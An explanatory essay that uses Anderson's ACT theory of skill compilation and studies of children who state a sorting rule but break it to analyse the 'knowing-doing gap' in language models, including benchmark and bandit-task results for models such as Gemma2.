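# Human skill learning as a model for language models that know a rule and do not follow it

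## The theory of how a stated rule becomes a skill

Language models sometimes state a rule correctly and then act against it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports an experiment that measured this in the Hotelling market, a textbook economics problem in which competing sellers choose places along a line and customers buy from the nearest one. On one group of tasks, the researchers scored separately whether a model described the right strategy and whether it carried that strategy out. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, described the right strategy roughly 30% of the time. It turned the description into the right action once in 135 judgments.

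GPT-5-mini, a later model, acted correctly in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the condition. In its best condition, it described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and acted correctly in the same percentage. The researchers treat the gap between the two as closed there, which seems too generous because their table still lists a gap of 14.8%. Presumably the model described the right strategy but played the wrong one in some cases, and did the reverse in equally many.

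The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model states the right rule or choice and how often it acts on it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to a model that writes out a correct algorithm and then fails to execute it. Young children and some patients with brain damage also state rules and then break them. Psychologists have a detailed account of how a person gets from a rule they can recite to a skill they can use, and people who write about language models have borrowed its vocabulary. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of whether models can apply the methods of expert investors, uses it to explain why a model might know each of Warren Buffett's checks on a company but not their order or when a failed check should end the evaluation. *TTSE* (2026), a design for software agents that learn from experience, borrows more cautiously. It adopts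 the psychological distinction between knowing a rule and having a skill as a plausible starting point, but does not claim that models contain it as an identifiable structure.

### Facts, productions and interpretation

The psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1964 that people learn a skill in three stages. Wulf's *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals* describes the first, the cognitive stage, as the one in which learners try to work out what the task requires. They often talk themselves through the task. In the associative stage, they find and correct the errors in their first understanding, and gradually stop talking themselves through it. In the autonomous stage, their performance keeps improving slowly, often indefinitely.

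In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) proposed a mechanism behind these stages and built it into ACT, a computer simulation of human thinking. ACT holds knowledge in two forms. Declarative knowledge consists of facts that a person can state, including the wording of a rule. Procedural knowledge consists of if-then units called productions. When the goal and the situation match the "if" part of a production, the system does what the "then" part specifies. *Understanding ACT-R* (Whitehill, 2013), a tutorial on a later version of the theory, gives "The bank is closed on Sundays" as an example of a fact and "If I am hungry, then eat" as an example of a production.

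In ACT, only productions act, and a fact has no effect until a production uses it. *Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee, 2003) describes facts as inert for this reason. When ACT adds the column 4, 8, 3, for example, one production looks up the fact that 4 and 8 make 12, and it takes a production to use that fact.

Several productions often match at once, and ACT chooses among them by specificity and strength. A more specific production, such as one for the plural of "man", takes precedence over a general one that adds an "s". A production gains strength each time it succeeds, so an exception that comes up rarely may be too weak to apply before the general rule does. Anderson used this to explain why irregular forms tend to be common words and why children go through a period of using them only some of the time.

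A learner who has just heard a new rule knows it as a fact but has no production for it. Anderson proposed that the learner can still act on the rule by using interpretive procedures they already have, which are general routines that retrieve a stated rule and apply it step by step to the case at hand. He tested the idea on three high-school students who had just read a textbook page on two-column proofs, in which the student writes statements on the left and a reason for each on the right. The page listed the permitted kinds of reason (givens, definitions, postulates, theorems) and showed one example. It gave no sequence of steps, yet the students could make a fair attempt at the exercises.

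The simulated student already has general routines for working through a list of exercises and for trying a list of methods in order. The first line of the proof states that two segments are congruent. The student tries the first method, "given", finds the statement among the givens, and writes "given". The second line states that the segments are equal in length. The student tries the givens again, finds no match, moves on to definitions, and finds one that yields equal length from congruence. These steps contain no geometry of their own, because the geometry comes in as data from the textbook page.

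All three students also made mistakes that matter for applying this theory to language models. Two of them accepted a postulate if its conclusion matched the line they had to justify, without checking whether its conditions held. The third lined up symbols that did not correspond. The students had the correctly worded postulates in front of them but lacked a sound general procedure for applying an if-then statement. A person who knows a rule and breaks it may therefore need a better way to interpret the rule rather than more practice.

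Anderson argued that learning should begin with facts, even though this is slow, because a new production controls behaviour directly and a bad one can do great harm. He imagined telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. If the child stored this as a production, every goal would count as achieved as soon as it arose, and the child would never do anything again. If the child stored it as a fact, existing procedures would soon run into contradictions, and the child would mark the claim as a lie, after which it would no longer have any influence.

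### Mary's telephone number

Interpretation is expensive. It takes repeated retrievals from long-term memory, proceeds in small steps, and fills up working memory, the small store of information a person has active at one time. Anderson saw students lose intermediate results and compute them again. With use, he argued, the mind converts the stated rule into productions, a process he named knowledge compilation. It has two parts, composition and proceduralization, and he explained both with the example of dialling a number. Two general productions are enough to dial any number:

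- *First digit.* If the goal is to dial a telephone number and some digit comes first in it, dial that digit.
- *Next digit.* If the goal is to dial a telephone number and you have just dialled one of its digits, dial the one that follows.

Mary's number is 432-2815. At first, a caller has to retrieve it as a fact and keep it in mind. The caller uses the first-digit production to identify 4 as the first digit and dial it, then uses the next-digit production to identify and dial 3 and each remaining digit in turn.

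Composition combines productions that fire in sequence into a single production. Here the result has a longer condition: if the goal is to dial a telephone number, and one digit comes first and another follows it, dial both in order. The new production saves a step, but it still works for any number, and the caller must still have the number in mind.

Proceduralization then builds the fact into the production by removing the parts of the condition that looked up digits and filling the blanks with the values they found. The result is "If the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3." Further rounds of both processes produce the single production "If the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815." The caller no longer has to retrieve the digits, but can use this production only to call Mary.

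In Anderson's formula, a task that takes *N* productions takes about *N* × *aⁿ* after *n* rounds of composition, where *a* is the proportion that remains after each round. When every neighbouring pair merges, *a* is one half, so the seven steps for a seven-digit number shrink to four, then two, then one. Composition has a limit, because a production whose condition is too large for working memory can never match. Proceduralization shortens the conditions, which allows more merging.

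Compilation does not erase the fact. Anderson knew of a few people who could dial a phone number but could no longer say it, and he thought they had forgotten it from disuse.

Anderson also thought it important that compilation works only on sequences that have already succeeded under interpretation, so the steps have passed any checks that the learner's other procedures impose. But compilation can remove those checks. Someone who follows written steps that include pulling a lever can stop and ask whether pulling it is safe today. Once the steps have merged into one, the person pulls the lever without a separate decision to do so. Anderson thought this was a reason for compilation to be gradual. He connected it, without offering data, with the folk wisdom that most errors in learning to fly come at the intermediate stage.

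### The evidence, and a change of mechanism

Anderson developed compilation to explain a change in one student who worked through geometry exercises aloud. The exercises followed a textbook section on two postulates about congruent triangles, side-angle-side and side-side-side. On the first problem that needed side-angle-side, the student read the postulate out, paused many times, found one pair of sides, then the other, worried about where the right angles fitted in, and went back to read the postulate again. Four problems later, the student named the postulate almost immediately. Anderson noted that the student was now faster, no longer recited the postulate, and applied it in one step instead of piece by piece. He took the missing recitation as a sign that the student no longer called the stated rule to mind.

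This is weak evidence for such a specific mechanism. The student called the later answer a guess and remarked that there were only two candidates. Anyone who knows that the exercises cover two postulates can choose between them quickly without having compiled either.

Better support comes from effects that Anderson did not design the mechanism to explain. In one standard task, people memorise a short list of letters and then judge whether a new letter belongs to it. They answer more slowly when the list is longer, but after hundreds of trials with the same list, its length matters less and less. Compilation would produce this because the learner forms a separate production for each letter ("if it is a J, say yes") and no longer needs to keep the list in mind.

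Practice can do harm, as in the Einstellung effect, which the psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated in 1942. His subjects solved several geometry problems by proving triangles congruent. When they were then given a problem with a much shorter proof, many still used the long method, and they did so more often than people without the earlier practice. On Anderson's account, composition had merged the long method into one strong production, and its detailed condition removed the advantage that the production for the shorter proof would otherwise have had. Half a dozen problems can be enough to cause this, whereas the letter task took hundreds of trials. Anderson concluded that merging steps is quick and that building in particular facts is slow.

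Taatgen and Lee report that Anderson gave up the original form of knowledge compilation in 1998, because it lacked empirical evidence and because the simulations learned faulty productions that made them loop endlessly or stop too early. Its replacement, production compilation, is part of ACT-R, the successor to ACT. It does both jobs of knowledge compilation in one operation on two productions that fire in sequence, and it allows each production at most one retrieval from memory. Taatgen and Lee give the example of adding three numbers. The older mechanism could have learned one production that adds any three numbers in a single step, which people cannot do even after long experience. Production compilation can learn only specific sums, such as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and only if they keep coming up.

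The revised mechanism also delays the use of a newly compiled production. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that ACT-R gives the new production a low utility, a running estimate of how well it serves the goal, so the system keeps selecting the original pair at first. The new production's utility rises each time the system compiles it again, and after enough repetitions the system selects it over the pair. Soar, a rival simulation that Laird develops, can use a new rule after learning it once. But when his group tried to match human learning closely, they had to change Soar so that it also needed repetition.

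Taatgen and Lee simulated people learning an air traffic control game, and one of their examples shows how a player can learn to break a stated rule. The game's rules limit which aircraft may use a short runway in which weather. A player successfully lands a DC-10 on the short runway, then later recalls that success and repeats it. Compilation turns the memory into a production: if you have to land a DC-10, use the short runway. In some weather, following this production breaks the rules the player was told. Taatgen and Lee attribute the error to a strategy of relying on past successes, not to the learning mechanism.

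### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation a little more probable. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts or tasks, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

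When someone then uses the model, its weights stay fixed. The model works from its context, which is the text of the instructions, the question and whatever the model has written so far. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so the model can use earlier steps in later ones.

When a model applies a rule from its context in written steps, the process looks much like what Anderson calls interpretation, and the chain of thought corresponds to the student's muttering. A change in the weights that produces the right action without the rule in the context looks like compilation. The analogy fails in three places.

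Practising a task changes a person, but a model's weights stay the same however many times it applies a rule from its context, unless someone trains it on the results.

Models also get different feedback from human learners. Anderson's learner notices at each step whether a goal has succeeded. In pretraining, the only feedback is whether the model correctly predicted the next word in someone else's text, so it can receive a great deal of training on how people word a rule and none on whether it has followed one. Reinforcement learning is closer to human practice, though a single score often covers a long output with many steps.

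ACT stores facts and productions separately, while a language model's training adjusts a single set of weights, whatever the text contains. Reciting a rule is itself a behaviour that training has shaped, so a correct recitation does not show that the model holds the rule in a form its other behaviour can use.

Writers on language models disagree about where procedural knowledge is found. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), the model learns procedures implicitly and keeps them in long-term memory, and fine-tuning is a way to instil or refine them. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) also places fine-tuned procedures in the weights, but argues for keeping some procedures in explicit written form because those in the weights are brittle and nobody can inspect them. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) treats the weights as a memory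 for facts and reserves the word "procedural" for separate skills that an agent retrieves when it needs them. This nearly reverses Anderson's definitions. Under those, a written procedure that a model has to retrieve and read is declarative, even if its content is practical, unless it is program code that a computer runs directly.

### What the theory predicts

In this theory, "procedural" covers mental steps, such as choosing a postulate or carrying a digit, as well as bodily skills such as cycling. Conway-Smith's *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) extends Fitts and Anderson's account to wholly mental skills, such as controlling one's own attention.

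Some researchers dispute the division itself. Zhang (2026), in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*, argues that a production about sums also expresses an understanding of the world, and that ACT-R's productions are not what most people mean by procedural memory, such as knowing how to drive. Zhang prefers CLARION, a simulation in which skill develops first and the system extracts stated rules from its own successful actions, but concedes that it has reproduced fewer human behaviours than ACT-R. Other researchers explain skill as memory for particular cases. As evidence for this view, Taatgen and Wallach's *Skill Acquisition* cites the finding that repeating one problem improves performance on that problem but not on others. Compilation predicts much the same result, so the finding does not show which explanation is right.

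Whitehill complains instead that the literature on ACT-R is vague and inconsistent and never specifies when proceduralization will occur. The gradual rise in utility that Laird describes partly answers this, but it does not establish how many repetitions a language model would need. The predictions below therefore concern only the direction of an effect.

1. **A learner can follow a newly told rule at once, slowly, by interpreting it.** For a model, this means a rule in the context and room to write out the steps. If it fails even then, the fault may lie in the interpretation, as it did with the geometry students.

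2. **Direct control comes only from using the rule on examples.** Text that merely states a rule should give a model something to retrieve and nothing that acts by itself. A model that had seen only descriptions of a behaviour, and then showed the behaviour without first writing the description out, would count against the theory, provided it was not retrieving the description silently.

3. **A learner can hold a fact that does not control behaviour, and can disregard it after judging it false.** A compiled production carries no such mark. Anderson thought faulty procedures much harder to correct than faulty facts.

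4. **A learner can use a fact in either direction and a compiled skill only in the direction of practice.** Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, found that people who practised two-way rules for four or five days gradually became better at using them in the practised direction.

5. **Practice merges steps and ends recitation, at the price of generality.** The loss need not be permanent. In the 1982 theory a child with one production for saying "my coat" and another for "my ball" can form a general one that covers any object. A fair test therefore has to look at cases outside the practised set, and to take account of how varied the practice was.

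6. **A practised rule may stop being statable through disuse.** This is the weakest of the seven, since the theory allows the loss without requiring it. A model that can still state a rule after long practice refutes nothing.

7. **A well-practised habit can beat a newly told rule.** The new rule can reach behaviour only by way of slow interpretation, and a strong production may have acted before the interpretation is complete.

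## Children and patients who state a rule and break it

The closest human parallel to a model that recites a rule and then breaks it comes from a card game for preschool children, the Dimensional Change Card Sort. The game uses two trays, marked with pictures such as a blue rabbit and a red boat. The child receives cards that match each tray in only one respect, such as red rabbits and blue boats. The experimenter explains that in the colour game, blue cards go with the blue rabbit and red cards with the red boat. After a few cards, the experimenter announces a switch to the shape game, in which rabbits go with the rabbit and boats with the boat. Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, even though the experimenter repeats the new rules for every card. Children who start with shape have the same trouble switching to colour.

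### How often children fail to switch

*The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) reviews the early experiments. In 1995, Frye, Zelazo and Palfai gave children five cards to sort before the switch and five after it. Every child sorted correctly before the switch. Afterwards, 65% of the three- to four-year-olds failed, while 75% of the five-year-olds passed, which meant sorting at least four cards correctly. When the same children played again with two different dimensions, 70% of the younger group failed and 70% of the older group passed. *Development of reference assignment in children* reports a similar age difference in a later sample, where 5 of 20 three-year-olds and 16 of 24 five-year-olds switched.

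Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) then asked children who were still sorting by the old rule, colour, about the new one: "Where do the boats go in the shape game?" Almost every child pointed to the correct tray. When the experimenter told them to play the shape game, nearly all of them sorted the next card by colour.

To check whether the children's hands were simply repeating a movement, the same researchers ran another version in which the children kept their hands on a pair of handprints and answered aloud, naming either Ernie's box or Big Bird's. A child would say that rabbits go in Ernie's box in the shape game, and a moment later would send a red rabbit to Big Bird's. Nearly all the children still failed to switch.

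### Two questions of unequal difficulty

Munakata and Yerys (2001) objected that the question about the rule was easier than the sorting. "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" mentions only a shape, but the card in the child's hand has both a shape and a colour, which match different trays. When Munakata and Yerys asked "Where do the red trucks go in the shape game?", children often got the question wrong as well. Once the question and the sorting were closer in difficulty, the gap between what children said and what they did largely disappeared.

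An experiment by Jacques and colleagues (1999) supports the objection. Children watched a puppet play the game and judged whether it sorted correctly. Three- and four-year-olds approved when the puppet stuck to the old rule and called it wrong when it followed the new one. The children had nothing to sort and no movement to hold back, so they must have made the wrong decision about the card, not just failed to carry out a correct one.

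The objection changes how we describe the failure, but a child who says where boats go and then misplaces a blue boat has still stated a rule and broken it. The child cannot work out what the rule requires for a card that also fits the old rule. In Anderson's terms, this is a failure of interpretation, like that of the geometry students.

Experiments on language models need the same control. Reciting a rule may involve no conflict, while the task that follows may contain a strong cue for a different response. If a model recites the rule correctly but fails the task, part of the knowing-doing gap may come from comparing an easy question with a hard one. It would be fairer to ask the model what the rule requires in the same case it is about to act on.

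### A rule held in mind against a habit

*Active versus latent representations* (Morton and Munakata, 2002) explains the card game results with a simulated neural network that has two kinds of memory. Active memory holds the current rule as continuing activity in units that stand for the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. Latent memory consists of changes in connection strength elsewhere in the network. Each time the network sorts by colour, the connections it uses get stronger, which makes it more likely to sort by colour again.

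The active units also send activity back to themselves, which keeps the rule active after the instruction has ended. Morton and Munakata modelled a child's development by strengthening this feedback. With weak feedback, the network sorted perfectly before the switch but kept to the old rule afterwards, whereas stronger feedback allowed it to switch. Their account also covers the unequal questions. A question that mentions only shapes does not trigger the colour habit, so even a weakly held rule is enough to answer it.

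*Prefrontal cortex and dynamic categorization tasks* describes a similar model, in which the frontal cortex strengthens the features relevant to the current task while other areas store the links between stimuli and responses. This strengthening matters most when a sorting rule reverses and the old links favour the wrong response.

In a language model, active memory corresponds most closely to a rule in the context, and latent memory to the weights. But unlike the connections in Morton and Munakata's network, a language model's weights do not change during the card game. So if a researcher ran the game in a single conversation, the colour rule and the shape rule would both be text in the context. To reproduce the conflict between a held rule and a stored habit, the researcher would need a habit that the model had acquired in training.

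### How much practice does the old rule need?

In the 1996 study of the card game, children failed to switch to the new rule after sorting just one card by the old one. This is evidence against the view that they fail because they have practised the old rule too much, at least in its simple form. Zelazo and colleagues consider it unlikely, though not impossible, that one card creates a habit strong enough to explain the failure. Morton and Munakata's account can explain the result to some extent, since a slight habit can override the new rule if the child holds that rule weakly enough. The failure would then be due more to the weak hold on the new rule than to the amount of practice with the old one.

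Compilation explains this less easily, because a new production needs repetition before it takes over. After one card, the colour rule should still be a fact that the child interprets. The competition is then between two stated rules, neither of which has had time to be compiled.

The pattern of errors also fits poorly with a contest between a strong production and a weak one. In ACT, the time needed to select a production varies at random and is shorter on average for a stronger production. Anderson assumed an exponential distribution with a mean of *a*/*s*, where *s* is the production's strength and *a* is a constant. Suppose that the colour and shape productions are equally specific and that whichever is selected first acts. The chance that colour wins is then its share of their combined strength:

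*P*(colour) = *s*(colour) / (*s*(colour) + *s*(shape))

If the colour production is four times as strong as the other, it wins 80% of the time, so a child would sort all five cards by colour only about once in three games, and most children would produce a mixture. Yet in the 1995 study, 89% of the results were either five cards right or five cards wrong. For independent contests to give such consistent results, one production would have to win about 98% of the time, which requires it to be roughly 40 times as strong as the other. Sorting a few cards is unlikely to create such a difference. The calculation is rough, because a production may gain strength as it wins, but it suggests that children settle on one game and stay with it.

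Three-year-olds know both pairs of rules and can use either pair alone, but Zelazo and colleagues propose that they lack a further rule for choosing between them: use the colour rules in the colour game and the shape rules in the shape game. The researchers found that children of this age could usually follow four sorting rules at once as long as no card fell under two conflicting rules, so the number of rules to remember is unlikely to explain the failure.

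A result from Perner and Lang (2002) fits this proposal badly. Children first put horses with the horse and fish with the fish, then had to switch to a "wrong" game in which horses went with the fish and fish with the horse. They did well even though the two pairs of rules conflict completely. Conflict seems to cause the most trouble when the child also has to shift attention from one feature of a card to another.

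In further experiments, Zelazo and colleagues changed the cards at the moment of the switch:

| Cards before the switch, sorted by colour | Cards after the switch, sorted by shape | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue rabbits and boats | Red and blue flowers and cars | Children often kept to the old rule |
| Red and blue rabbits and boats | Yellow and green flowers and cars | Children usually switched |
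| Red rabbits and blue boats | Green rabbits and yellow boats | As hard as the standard game |

The middle row shows that children can follow a new pair of shape rules with no practice when the old colours and shapes are gone. More surprisingly, the last row shows that they have as much trouble as before even when no card is red or blue and the old rules no longer apply to anything. Zelazo and colleagues conclude that using one rule suppresses the rule it competes with, so sorting rabbits and boats by colour makes the shape rules for rabbits and boats harder to use later. This suppression could happen quickly, and it does not require the old rule to have become a skill.

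### Patients, neglected goals and water jars

Adults with damage to the prefrontal cortex can also have trouble giving up an old rule. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, an examiner shows the patient four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The patient has to discover by trial and error how to match further cards to them. After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage keep using the old one despite repeated errors.

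The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner reported this in 1963. She tested 71 patients before and after surgery for epilepsy, and 23 others who had already had their operations. According to *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, a Spanish university poster that summarises her study, no patient with damage to the dorsolateral part of the frontal lobe (its upper outer surface) got beyond the third round. Patients with damage farther back in the brain did not have this difficulty. Zelazo and colleagues point to at least one later study that did not agree.

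The Wisconsin test is a looser parallel to a model that recites a rule, because nobody tells the patient the rule. A patient may fail to notice that the rule has changed, fail to find the new one, or find it and not use it. The children's card game avoids this ambiguity because the experimenter tells the child the rules.

The psychologist John Duncan studied goal neglect, a failure closer to the one in language models. He had people read letters aloud from one of two columns, and a symbol partway through indicated which column to read from next. Some people ignored the symbol, although they had understood the instruction and could still explain it afterwards. This happened mostly in patients with frontal damage and in healthy people with low scores on reasoning tests. The people who ignored the symbol had very little time to form a habit of reading from the wrong column.

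The role of practice is clearer in Luchins's best-known demonstration of the Einstellung effect, which used water jars. To measure 100 litres with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres, people fill the largest jar, pour off 21 litres, then pour off 3 litres twice. After several problems that need this method, they are asked to measure 20 litres with jars that hold 23, 49 and 3 litres. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. People who have practised the long method often keep using it. Compilation explains this as well as it explains the geometry version. But these people have not broken a rule, because their answer is correct and nobody has told them to find a shorter method.

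### Why more practice may be the wrong remedy

Several things help children follow the new rule without the practice a teacher would prescribe if they had simply not proceduralized it. Towse and colleagues (2000) asked children who had failed the task to say what was on the card, and prompted them if they did not mention the feature that now mattered. About a third of them then sorted correctly. In a study by Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond, 78% of three- to four-year-olds passed when they had to label the cards. Four-year-olds normally pass, but they tended to fail when the sorted cards stayed face up in the trays, with the old feature visible.

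Towse and colleagues also found that children did better when the experimenter demonstrated the new rule with a few cards. This result is more favourable to Anderson's theory, in which learners use examples to turn a stated rule into a skill. But a demonstration also shows the child which feature to look at, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Even younger children fail when they have no old rule to overcome. Zelazo and Reznick (1991) asked children aged about two and a half to sort pictures into two boxes, one for things found inside the house and one for things found outside. The children could say that a snowman belongs outside, but they could not reliably put its picture in the right box. In a later study, 32-month-olds still failed when the experimenter repeated the rules, said that the card showed something that goes outside, and rewarded correct answers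 with stickers. When they made a mistake, they had usually chosen the same box as for the previous card. Three-year-olds managed the original task at once. They had not practised these rules, so they seem to have become better at following stated rules in general.

So a failure to proceduralize the new rule probably doesn't explain why the three-year-olds break it, since they can follow it without training when nothing competes with it. Heavy practice with the old rule is only part of the explanation. Training on the new rule might still help, because a strong enough production would act without the child having to choose between games. But this would bypass the difficulty, so its success would not show that a lack of practice had caused the failure.

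### A test of models with rules that go against habit

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a similar problem. In 100 of the benchmark's 300 items, the model receives a rule with one to three examples, then up to 15 exchanges of misleading conversation on related matters. It then gets a new problem that calls for the rule without repeating it, and only its first attempt counts. One rule reverses the usual order of source and destination in a computer command. Another defines an operation Ω by *a* Ω *b* = 2*a* + *b*², so that 3 Ω 2 is 10. Others forbid a square on a game board or the use of the first person.

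The researchers call this ability procedural memory. Another 100 items test what they call classical conditioning, in which the model must learn from bad outcomes. For example, a tool might fail four times when the user asks for diagnostics. After two unrelated exchanges, the user asks for diagnostics again, and the model passes if it uses another tool or gives a warning. The remaining items test whether a vivid passage influences the model's later creative writing.

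Qin and colleagues tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct first attempts:

| Model | Rule stated, with examples | Lesson learned from bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.67 | 41.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.33 | 69.67 |
| GPT-5 | 75.33 | 64.00 |
| GPT-4o | 61.67 | 43.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.67 | 38.33 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score of all 17 models on stated rules. Five doctoral students in computer science scored 100% on everything, which shows that people can solve the items, but the sample is narrow. Their perfect score on the creative-writing items is also puzzling, because the published scale for the models ends at 95.

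The stated-rule items test whether a model can keep following a stated rule amid distractions. This makes them a test of interpretation, and calling them a test of procedural memory seems wrong. The rule is still in the context when the model answers, and a whole item is only about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) long. The model's weights have not changed, so nothing has turned the rule into a skill in Anderson's sense.

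In preliminary tests, average accuracy fell from 58.4% to 50.1% when the misleading conversation grew from about 200 to about 500 tokens, and was still 49.5% at 2,000 tokens. If models were steadily forgetting the rule as the conversation grew, accuracy should have kept falling.

The researchers also stored the key rule in Mem0, an external memory system, for the model to retrieve. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 76.33% to 77%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved from 50.67% to 62%, judging from its reported average. The small model had apparently been losing track of some rules. DeepSeek-R1's errors must mostly have another cause, such as misapplying a rule it still had or failing to recognize that the rule applied to the new problem.

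Combining rules may be part of the difficulty. The five best models scored 93.8% on items about surface formatting and only 60% on procedures with several rules. The models' existing habits may contribute too, since Qin and colleagues chose rules that go against what models usually do. But the benchmark has no matching set of equally complicated rules that agree with those habits, so it cannot show how much of the failure comes from the conflict. The misleading exchanges do not settle this either, because the instructions for writing them required different names from those in the rule. A conversation about a function *F* would be followed by one about *G* or *H*. Unlike the colour game, these exchanges do not give the model a competing response to the same cue.

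The items about bad outcomes resemble the Wisconsin test, because the model has to work out from feedback what to stop doing. Across these items, models did better when they had to adopt a preference (75%) than when they had to hold something back (17.6%). They learned to prefer a directory 72% of the time, but learned to avoid jargon after a user showed confusion only 4% of the time. A strong habit from training would explain this, though an error message about a directory may also be clearer feedback than a user's confusion.

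The benchmark scores what a model does with the new problem but does not check whether a model that failed could still state the rule, so it cannot measure a knowing-doing gap. To do that, researchers would have to ask the model to state the rule and say what it requires in the same problem, then compare both answers with what the model did. They would also need to repeat the test with equally difficult rules that do not oppose a trained habit. If the model failed only on the rules that opposed a habit, it would be much like the three-year-old with the red rabbit.

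## A model that works out the best choice and picks another

A fair way to measure the knowing-doing gap is to ask a model what a rule requires in the case it is about to act on. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this with a gambling task in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They told Gemma2 27B, an open Google model from 2024 with 27 billion weights, to write down a rule for choosing between buttons, work out the value the rule gave each button, and then press one. The model usually worked out values that pointed to the right button but then usually pressed a different one.

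### The task and the rule

Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. The model is in a room with several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward that varies around a fixed average, and the model does not know the averages. It presses one button per turn for 50 turns and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A list in the context shows every earlier press and its reward. The model has to try other buttons to find out whether any is better than the best one so far, but it wastes turns if it keeps trying bad ones.

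The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by adding a bonus to each button's average payoff. The bonus is larger for buttons that the player has pressed less often. Gemma2 used this formula:

value = average payoff + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses so far, *n* is the number of presses of that button, and ln is the natural logarithm. The player presses the button with the highest value. Suppose a player has pressed red seven times, blue three times and green never:

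| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Green | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The player presses green first because its bonus involves dividing by zero, which counts as infinite. So the player has to try every button once before doing anything else. Without a green button, the player would press blue. Red has paid more on average, but blue has been pressed only three times and may still turn out to be better.

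Schmied and colleagues ran 64 games and gave the model up to 2,048 tokens per turn. To score "knowing", they checked whether the values the model wrote ranked the same button highest as the true values they had calculated. The numbers didn't have to be exact, because the model was bad at square roots and logarithms. To score "doing", they called an action optimal if the button had the highest value of all, and greedy if it had the highest value among the buttons already tried. An action that met both definitions counted as optimal. In the example, green is optimal and blue is greedy. Red counts as "other", although it has the best average and most people would call it the greedy choice.

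By this standard, 87% of the calculations were correct, or 89% according to the paper's appendix. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the actions that followed a correct calculation. According to the introduction, 64% were greedy, but according to the results section, 58% were greedy and 21% were optimal. Whichever figure is right, the model acted on a correct calculation much less than half the time.

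### Where the mistake happens

Under these definitions, a greedy action can be a mistake only while some button is untried, a consequence that Schmied and colleagues do not discuss. Once the model has tried every button, the best one it has tried is also the best overall, so pressing it counts as optimal. In every greedy mistake, then, the model pressed a button it had already tried instead of a new one.

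This makes the failure narrower than "the model knows and does not act", and the knowledge less impressive. While a button was untried, the model could get credit for knowing by noticing that it was untried and writing down infinity. The mistakes are also not independent, because a model that never presses the yellow button can repeat the same mistake on every turn until the game ends.

Schmied and colleagues print one of the model's responses in full. Gemma2 had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated a value of 1.47 for green and 1.17 for blue, though the formula gives about 1.59 for blue. It correctly gave all the other buttons an infinite value and wrote that it would explore them later. Then it wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green.

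In this example, the model drew the wrong conclusion from correct values and acted on it. This still counts as knowing without doing, because the scoring covers only the values and not the conclusion that follows them. Any of the other mistakes could have the same form, but one response is not enough to tell.

Gemma2's mistake resembles that of the geometry students who misapplied a correctly worded postulate. It had the rule "choose the highest" and the numbers to apply it to, but got the comparison wrong. Anderson's novices make mistakes when they lose intermediate results from working memory, but that cannot explain this mistake, since the values were in the context a few lines above the choice.

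A strong habit of stopping the search for better buttons early might explain why the model went wrong in this particular direction. When the researchers let the models choose their own strategy, Gemma2 27B tried only 65% of the buttons in 50 turns when there were ten, and it had mostly stopped trying new ones after about ten turns. When there were 20 buttons, it tried 45%. The smallest version, Gemma2 2B, tried 40% of the buttons when there were ten. It also repeated whatever button appeared many times in a row in the context, doing so in up to 96% of cases, even when another button had given a higher reward. The 27B model did this only 14% of the time.

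In ACT, though, a habit overrides a rule the learner has just been told by acting before the slow interpretation of the rule has finished. Gemma2 had finished all its arithmetic before it chose, so the habit would have to affect the comparison itself. The model may instead be treating infinity as a missing value. Researchers could test this by replacing infinity with a large number such as 1,000. If the model then pressed the untried buttons, habit would be a poor explanation.

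Another result from Schmied and colleagues supports the narrower reading. When they made the 27B model try every button once at the start of each game, it did almost as well as the UCB rule. The model could choose sensibly once it had tried every button, but it had trouble trying them all on its own.

### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models, Gemma2 2B and 9B, with reinforcement learning, using the buttons' payoffs as the reward. After 30,000 updates, both models lost less to bad choices. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, although at 10,000 updates it was lower than before training. When the context contained up to ten repetitions of a button, the 2B model pressed the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. With more repetitions, it still strongly favored the most frequent button.

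They also trained the 2B model on tic-tac-toe, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program it rose from −0.95 to 0, so the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average.

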